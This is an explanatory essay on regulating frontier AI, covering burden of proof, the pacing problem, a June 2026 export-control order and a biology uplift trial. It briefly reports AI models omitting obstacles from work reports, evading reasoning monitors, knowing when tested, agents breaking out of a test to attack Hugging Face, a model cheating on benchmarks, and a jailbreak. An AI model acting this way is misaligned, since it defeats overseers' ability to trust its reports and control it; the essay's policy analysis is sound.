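# When to regulate fast-moving AI, and whether developers should have to show that it is safe

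## What can a regulator ask of an AI developer?

Frontier AI regulation is the body of rules that governments apply, or propose to apply, to the few companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so US lawmakers usually set a threshold for the computation used to train the model, such as more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and often add a minimum for the developer's revenue or its spending on computing. European thresholds are lower, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes.

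Most of these rules aim at catastrophic risk. In US laws and bills, this roughly means a risk of more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage from a short list of causes. These are chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; serious crimes that an AI system commits with little human control; and, in most bills, the developer's loss of control over the system. Researchers sometimes use a much higher threshold, such as the tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) had in mind in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. No incident that a leading AI company has disclosed so far has caused harm even on the US scale, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note on one of the bills by the law firm Baker Botts.

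### Six rules for one release

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest version of its most advanced model. The company already had its test results the evening before. In one internal test using recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, Astra ran its own code on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for the previous version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and the lower "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. Both thresholds come from the company's safety framework, the document in which a developer states which risks it tests for, the thresholds at which it acts, and the safeguards it then applies. What OpenAI would have to do at that point depends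 on which of six kinds of rule it faces.

The lightest requirement is a warning to users. OpenAI's tests showed that Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave out obstacles it had run into when reporting on finished work. Under a warning rule, the company would have to tell customers this and advise them to check the output. Companies also use such notices to decline responsibility for results, and "disclaimer" can refer to either use. OpenAI would not have to show anyone the tests behind the warning, and the warning would not reach outsiders, such as someone whose server a criminal attacks with Astra's help.

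A publication rule would require OpenAI to issue a risk report. It already does this voluntarily through system cards, which developers publish with a model to describe its tests, capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, on the model's ability to help improve AI systems, on safeguards, and on the company's internal use of the model. Its "Critical" rating is self-reported, because OpenAI wrote the threshold, graded the model against it and published the grade. The card also includes unfavorable findings. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's admissions that Astra shows more signs of knowing when it is being tested and that in some tests it is better than its predecessor at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. But a reader who doubts a figure in the card cannot rerun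 the test.

Independent verification, or an audit, would close part of that gap. OpenAI would have to give an outside body access to the model or its records so that it could check the company's claims. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares this to an accounting firm checking a set of accounts. Some outside testing already happens. The security firm Irregular found that Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, though it failed the 15 hardest challenges. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the previous version, has sections on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research. But those sections are part of the developer's own report, and an audit rule could let someone else choose the questions and publish the answers.

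A regulator could instead ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that Astra is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. As Buhl and colleagues put it, the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Developers of weaker models could argue that the models lacked the ability to do grave harm. OpenAI's own "Critical" rating makes that argument very hard to sustain for cyberattacks, so OpenAI's case would have to rest on the strength of the safeguards. The regulator would not need the power to refuse. Buhl and colleagues suggest governments might begin by only collecting safety cases, to learn how to review them, and take on enforcement powers later if the risks prove serious.

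Pre-release approval adds the power to refuse, so under such a rule OpenAI could not release Astra until a public authority had accepted the evidence. The nearest US precedent dates from June 2026, when OpenAI limited an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers whom the Trump administration had approved. An executive order of that month provides for vetting of up to 30 days before release and describes participation as voluntary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI went along but said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. Where no approval rule applies, the developer decides. In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, by its own account, the model did not stay within the scope of its instructions well enough (*OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, Bloomberg,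 2026). Nobody outside the company had the same information on which to base that decision.

Under liability, the last of the six, OpenAI would have no obligation to meet on the evening before release. If Astra later caused harm, the victims or the state could sue the company. California brought a similar case against OpenAI on 16 November, over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the state's filing, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 AI agents, software systems that carry out tasks with limited human direction, broke out of an OpenAI test and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. The state wants court orders, penalties of $2,500 per violation and any profits from the alleged misconduct. The suit is therefore broader than a claim for compensation, but it too leaves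 proof in court until after the harm. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the case yet.

The six rules differ in who holds the relevant information, when they take effect, and who bears the burden of proof. Either the developer must show that the AI is acceptably safe, or a regulator or victim must show that it is dangerous.

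| Rule | Who holds the information | Who bears the burden of proof | When the rule works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to users | The developer; users get a summary | The user or victim | The warning comes before harm, its legal effect after |
| Published risk report | The developer; the public sees what the developer prints | Whoever disputes the report | Before harm |
| Independent verification | The developer and the auditor | The developer, on the claims that the auditor checks | Before harm, and again at each later audit |
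| Safety case | The developer and the regulator | The developer | Before harm |
| Pre-release approval | The developer and the approving authority | The developer | Before release |
| Liability | The developer, until investigators or a court obtain its records | The victim or the state | After harm, though the prospect of paying may change conduct earlier |

An AI model can cause harm before it is released. The models behind the Hugging Face attack were experimental versions that OpenAI was still testing, so a rule that applied only from release would not have covered them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act, one of the bills now in Congress, would have government evaluators test models before a company uses them internally.

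Governments can also combine the rules, and most serious proposals do. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve a safety case before it grants a licence, which combines two of the six rules. Buhl and colleagues describe another combination, in which a regulator uses the safety case after an accident to judge whether the developer was careless. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked Congress on 30 November for compulsory risk assessments, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, and a government power to halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* summarises his essay. The SAFE AI Act would combine government safety standards, a power to block release, and liability. An objection to one rule, such as that audits cannot stop a release, may therefore carry little weight against a package that also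 includes other rules.

### Why the burden of proof matters

Suppose nobody can tell whether Astra's safeguards would hold for six months against a skilled and patient attacker. With the same evidence, OpenAI can release the model if the regulator must prove it dangerous, but not if OpenAI must prove it safe. The burden of proof decides what happens when there is too little evidence, as is often the case with new AI models.

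One reason is that developers know far more about their models than regulators do. Before release, only the developer has the model, the records of its training and the logs of its misbehaviour. Buhl and colleagues add that expertise is concentrated in the companies, that they learn of new capabilities earlier, and that some of what their engineers know is tacit and would be hard to hand over even if they were required to share it. The US road safety agency crash-tests cars and publishes the results. By contrast, the federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent head, according to Associated Press' *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. It also depends on developers' cooperation to examine anything unreleased.

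California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told the state's investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If the allegation is true, the larger number came out only because the state opened an investigation, which it did after the harm.

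Requiring developers to prove that their AI is safe also gives them a reason to test it, because a missing test would count against them. Without that requirement, a company loses little by skipping a test and may even gain, since a bad result in its files could help a future plaintiff.

Developers, though, don't already have all the answers about safety. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents in July only when Hugging Face told it of the attack days later. A developer's own measurements are also less reliable when a model can tell that it is being tested. The case for placing the burden of proof on developers must therefore be that they are best placed to find out, at the least cost, whether a model is safe. That seems right, but Buhl and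 colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities. Requiring developers to prove that such a system is safe would in effect ban it until the science improves, which some people regard as the purpose of the rule and others as its main defect.

Much depends on how much proof the regulator wants. In a purely illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more per year. Few developers might ever meet a standard that strict, while a loose one would make the requirement a formality. Caution also has drawbacks. OpenAI tightened Astra's restrictions on cybersecurity requests before release, and acknowledges that this hampers some legitimate research into software flaws.

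### When to act, and what to demand

People often confuse two disputes about regulating AI. The first is about when a government should act. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious harm. The second dispute is about which of the six rules, or which mixture of them, a government should impose once it does act.

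When to regulate and what to require are largely separate questions. A legislator could act at once but require only published reports, or wait for proven harm and then impose very large damages. The questions are connected, though, because some rules produce evidence that the debate about timing lacks. Ziosi defends California's frontier AI law on this ground, arguing that it lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions, and gives public bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. Someone who is unsure whether strict rules are needed yet therefore has a reason to support reporting rules now. The strength of that reason depends on whether the reports can be trusted, since the companies that write them also profit from releasing the AI.

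In December 2026 the US federal government still relies mainly on voluntary commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that leading developers have promised to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Several states have passed binding laws on frontier models. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that bills before Congress go as far as requiring approval before release, but that there is no consensus on which ideas will survive. Models are doing more of their work without human direction, and advocates of compulsory audits say this is making them harder to oversee.

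## Can lawmaking keep pace with AI?

Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gave the standard account in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). He argued that new technologies arrive at an accelerating rate while the institutions that might oversee them are, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures deadlock, agencies' rules become hard to change, and courts move slowly. This leaves some technologies under outdated rules and others with no real oversight.

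One of his examples, on smog, shows that a rule can become obsolete even when lawmakers know the science will change. The US Congress tied the requirements for cleaning up polluted areas to an ozone standard, and in the same statute ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard from time to time. Once the standard changed, enforcing the old requirements would have been absurd. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), the book that contains his chapter, remarks in its introduction that anyone who took scientific progress seriously would have foreseen this problem.

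### From first draft to first duty

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023) points out that the draft regulated AI systems by their purpose, such as predicting whether a person will reoffend, and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and reached 100 million users in two months, which had taken Facebook four and a half years. Legislators then had to add duties for general-purpose models to a text built around specific uses, and they were still arguing over the most capable models in the last weeks before their December 2023 deal.

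The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties on general-purpose models began to apply a year later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. The EU has postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses, which were the core of the 2021 draft, to December 2027 and August 2028, largely because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready.

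California moved faster, taking 23 months to get from its first safety bill for frontier models to a binding law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The legislature passed it that August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in January 2025. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, less than 12 months after its introduction. Illinois followed with SB 315, which became law on 6 July 2026 and requires audits from 2028.

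US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of AI legislation on 4 June 2026. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, they split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The rules for frontier models were introduced on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, which went to a different committee. None of the bills had reached the House floor by 17 September, when Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and said he hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December.

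After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. The first draft, written only five months earlier, did not cover this subject. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

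### How fast the models change

The usual measure of AI's pace comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. A model with a 50% horizon of three hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert three hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes.

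METR times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks. It then runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. If *t* is the human time for a task, the curve gives the model's chance of success as 1/(1 + e^−(a − b log t)), where METR estimates *a* and *b* from the results. The 50% horizon is the *t* at which this chance is one half, which happens when a = b log t.

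*Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's figures for a series of well-known models. The table shows some of them alongside the legislative dates. The last two figures in the table come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Date | Step in lawmaking | A leading model of the time and its 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
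| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act | None listed (GPT-3.5, in 2022: 30 seconds) |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the Act | GPT-4: 4 minutes |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | GPT-5: 3 hours |
| July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315 | Claude Mythos Preview: at least 16 hours |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties agreed in 2023 | Claude Mythos Preview: at least 16 hours |

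Between the EU's agreement on duties for general-purpose models and the day it could enforce them, the horizon grew at least 240-fold.

Researchers disagree about how fast time horizons are growing. METR first estimated that they doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After METR added longer tasks in January 2026 and removed flawed ones, growth since 2024 looked more like tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong. That is a doubling about every three and a half months. The post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error, one recent source of gains, takes up a large share of computing budgets.

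A different test gives a far slower rate. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning before answering. Models such as GPT-5.5 managed questions that take people about three minutes, and that time horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019.

The choice of rate matters a great deal for a law with a long lead time. The first audits under Illinois's law come about 18 months after signature. At one doubling every four months, a round figure slightly slower than the forum post's rate, that is 4.5 doublings.

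| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.5 | about 22-fold |
| 7 months | 2.6 | about 6-fold |
| 12 months (no written reasoning) | 1.5 | about 3-fold |

Suppose the best model had a horizon of 16 hours when the law was signed. By the time the auditors first arrived, the horizon would be about nine working weeks if it doubled every four months, or about two and a half working weeks if it doubled every seven. Either way, the auditors would face systems quite unlike those the legislators had in mind. But the faster rate implies a model that could carry out a substantial project, while the slower rate implies one that could do a long assignment.

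METR warns against relying on the recent figures. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. At the four-month doubling rate, that interval covers about 15 months of progress. METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The method needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that the newest models leave relatively few tasks undone. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the set take 16 hours or more.

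OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment and extracting hidden solutions, which made its time horizon even harder to measure. METR's estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored those attempts, and it considers none of them reliable. The choice of scoring method changes the estimate about 24-fold, as much as 18 months of growth at the faster rate.

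METR has since tried to measure the pace from inside Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, where its staff worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, again with much uncertainty. It saw no obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion.

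The finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Outsiders cannot check the result, though, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

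The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour neat tasks that a machine can grade, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in messy real work. By his account, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. His argument that benchmarks overstate the length of tasks AI can complete is strong, because real projects involve other people, shifting goals and disputed results. His evidence for a slower trend is weaker, because it covers only four months at one company. He uses little or no Anthropic data because, he says, Anthropic has not published comparable figures, so his evidence and METR's latest evidence concern different companies.

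The exact doubling time is uncertain. But if a law has to be rewritten for each generation of models, even a doubling every seven months is too fast for a legislature that needs two years to pass a law and 18 months to put it into effect.

### Does a faster model need a new law?

Much of the case for alarm depends on that condition, which often does not hold. A time horizon measures capability, and a model with a horizon 22 times longer is not 22 times as dangerous. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released on 9 June 2026, are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and gave Mythos, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Their capability is the same, but the risk from each depends on its safeguards, who has access to it, and how well potential victims defend themselves.

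Risk does not always grow in proportion to capability. A small gain in capability may let a model find an unknown flaw in a power company's software, while a large gain in some other skill may change nothing important. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was a safety problem that made the horizon harder to interpret, but the horizon did not measure it as a danger. Legislators who want to know how fast risk is growing need evidence about incidents and safeguards as well as task lengths.

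General law also applies to new models without amendment. The duty to take reasonable care covers products that nobody had imagined when the courts developed it. In its suit over the Hugging Face attack, California argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance, a legal idea much older than computing. Broadly worded statutes also cover new models. The EU reached a political deal on its duties for general-purpose models when GPT-4 was the leading model, and those duties now apply to models with time horizons of many hours.

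This weakens Marchant's argument that laws go out of date more than his argument that they take too long to pass. Rules that list particular technologies or uses do go out of date, as the Commission's 2021 draft did within 20 months, but a general duty does so more slowly. A legislature still has to enact that duty, though, and the gap in federal law remains while Congress debates. The older law that fills the gap, such as nuisance or negligence, mostly applies after harm has occurred.

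### Eighteen days in June

Governments can also act very quickly. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. It required a licence before any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

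The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that they take effect at once and that the bureau need not publish a draft or invite comments. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this case as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

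On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. According to the company, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

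Anthropic later tested the claim and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities that the Amazon researchers had obtained from Fable. In one case Fable had also shown how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results. If they are right, the order took a capability off the market that anyone could still get elsewhere. The government has not published a technical account that would let outsiders judge whether Anthropic is right.

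Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does such assessments. He also confirmed that no other agency had reviewed the order and said the law didn't require it (S&P Global, 2026). Ordinary export licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments as well as Commerce.

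The legal basis was doubtful too. One of the two provisions the letter cited concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to every foreign national. The larger problem is that using a model over the internet may not count as an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that would let someone run a copy, stay on Anthropic's servers. The bureau had told industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill to give the bureau power over remote access was still pending in Congress.

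Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the Commerce Department might reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own system on the answers. Access would then pass on some of the technology itself. The essay finds this argument strained, because the same regulations do not treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner as an export, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from the program. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

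Acting quickly had some benefits. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and it promised the government earlier access to models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Whether the benefits justified 18 days without the models depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was, which is unclear from the public record.

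The episode still matters even though the controls have been lifted. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed the executive order on voluntary vetting before release. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now know that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow that path. HSF Kramer (2026), in *License to Model*, reasonably asks how voluntary the review still is. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, worries that individual enforcement decisions will accumulate until they work like a rule that nobody proposed or debated. Lifting the controls did not resolve these concerns because the authority for imposing them is unsettled, as Reddie (2026) had argued a few days earlier in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

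The June order shows that governments can keep up with AI. But the government acted quickly by leaving out published reasons, a stated standard and evidence that the other side can examine, which are most of what makes a legal decision open to challenge. Anthropic did not object to the power itself and has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent statutory process.

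### Devices for shortening the lag

Lawmakers have several ways to keep the law up to date without passing a new statute each time technology changes. In 2011, Marchant listed faster rulemaking, expiry dates, compulsory reviews, specialised courts and regulation by broad principle. Each method now under discussion for AI fixes one source of delay but tends to create another problem.

The most common way to keep pace is to put a broad duty in the statute and leave the detail to a code or technical standard, which experts can revise without the legislature. Ruth Carter and Marchant examine this approach in a chapter of the 2011 book, with finance as their example. They find that broad principles leave companies unsure what to do, and that over time the principles can become the detailed rules they were supposed to replace. The regulator also needs more information and cooperation from companies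 than it would under fixed rules. Brian Rappert, who worked on codes of conduct for biologists, reports in the same book that such codes have tended to describe what practitioners already do.

Codes can also be late. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models was due by May 2025 but appeared that July, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. A lack of standards for high-risk systems helped to delay all of the Act's rules for those systems.

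A capability trigger imposes duties based on what a model can do, so that they apply to a new kind of model as soon as it becomes dangerous. According to Saxena, the FRONTIER Act would set obligations this way. The trigger is only as reliable as the test it uses, and METR's trouble with its longest tasks suggests how soon a test can stop distinguishing between strong models. Scores may also be too high if a model cheats, or too low if it recognises the test and holds back. Developers usually run the tests first, even though a high score would bring them new obligations.

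Thresholds based on training computation avoid this difficulty. A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts, and an inspector can check the figure against the hardware. But better methods can produce more capable models with the same computation. According to Infobae, METR is confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration does not come from faster growth in computing power. If that is right, models below a fixed threshold such as 10^26 operations may soon match those the threshold was meant to cover.

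Company size is even easier to verify, and a threshold based on it goes out of date more slowly than a technical one. A minimum for revenue or research spending spares start-ups the cost of compliance, but it also exempts a small firm with a dangerous model. A law that applies only to developers above both a computation threshold and a revenue threshold misses any developer that falls below either one. Lawmakers could instead cover developers that exceed either threshold, but the law would then regulate many harmless models.

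A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. These clauses are meant to make legislators reconsider the law, but Lyn Gaudet and Marchant found that legislatures often renew expiring rules without much reconsideration. The June draft of the federal package would have displaced state laws on how companies build AI models, under a provision that expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. Growth over three years would be about 500-fold at the four-month doubling rate and about 35-fold at the seven-month rate, so a mistake in that provision could last through several generations of models. A shorter term would make Congress decide more often, and its record this year gives little reason to expect that it would decide on time. A review clause is milder, since it only requires someone to re-examine the rule. The ozone case shows how it can fail when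 the review updates one provision but not another that depends on it.

Another approach is to have licensed private verifiers check the models. The government sets the outcome it wants and licenses the verifiers, who write the tests and update them as models change. They can hire specialists and revise a test in weeks. METR's stay at Anthropic, though by invitation rather than under a licence, gives some idea of the possible speed. METR published its report a week after finishing 11 weeks of work that covered models Anthropic had not yet released. But METR depended on Anthropic, which controlled what the public could read. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, verifiers may win business by being lenient. The regulator then has to supervise them, which takes the same scarce expertise it lacked in the first place.

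Emergency powers are for cases in which even weeks are too long. The Future Society, a think tank, recommended that the EU's AI Office be able to order interim measures in urgent cases. A US statute could improve on the June letter by stating who may issue an order, what evidence they need, when the order expires and how a company can appeal. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write standards and a process of this kind. The standards are hard to draft because a loose one would permit another order on undisclosed evidence, while a strict one might keep officials from acting until an attack was under way. An agency with a quick emergency power also has less reason to write general rules. At the July hearing, when asked about the bureau's policies and its focus on enforcement, Kessler said he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

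A review clock gives an authority a fixed period to object and states what happens if it does not. The EU uses one for delegated acts, which let the Commission change details of a law without the full legislative procedure. Such an act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, so elected bodies keep a veto without having to vote on every update. A clock on the release of new models would delay developers relatively little, since a 30-day review lasts about a quarter of a four-month doubling time.

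It is difficult to choose what should happen when an agency misses its deadline for reviewing a model. If the model is approved automatically, an understaffed agency will let models through unexamined, and developers will gain by submitting their evidence late. If approval is refused instead, a backlog will block models that nobody decided to ban. Legislators can make automatic approval less risky by starting the review period only when the developer's file is complete, but an agency that wants more time can then keep finding the file incomplete.

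## Should regulators act before harm is proven?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, a government can cheaply change how it develops, but nobody can tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong.

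The economist Joshua Gans, writing in Business & Finance, gives the example of Thomas Midgley, who invented both a lead additive that made car engines more reliable and Freon, which made refrigeration practical. The lead poisoned people and Freon damaged the ozone layer. Governments banned both only after they were in wide use.

AI fits this pattern only in part. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. Even a hosted model becomes hard to withdraw when hospitals or software firms have built their work around it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people were already using leading AI systems every week by early 2026.

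That report, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, sets out the current form of the "evidence dilemma". Collingridge's difficulty was that knowledge comes late in a technology's life. AI poses a further difficulty because it keeps changing while researchers study it. Bengio and colleagues add that pre-release tests have become less reliable. They make no policy recommendations.

### A careful study of last year's models

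In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Leading models were outperforming experts on written benchmark questions about laboratory work, which gave reason for concern. But those questions did not test whether a model could help an untrained person carry out an experiment.

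Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 people with little or no laboratory experience to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the models' safety filters off, and another 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence.

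The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A gap that small could easily arise by chance (P = 0.759). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

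The researchers also pooled the results of all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut a novice's chances by about a quarter or multiplied them by more than two and a half. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

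The trial's last session took place on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared on 18 February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released that same month, has about four times the time horizon on software tasks of GPT-5, which participants could use from 7 August. The trial had clearly become a study of older models by the time it was published, although skill in software is a poor guide to skill in biology. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk.

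This trial does not prove danger, and it leaves room for a substantial effect, so it does not prove safety either. Neither a regulator nor a developer who had the burden of proof could meet it with this result. More trials would help, but each one takes months and the models change in the meantime.

### What is a year's wait worth?

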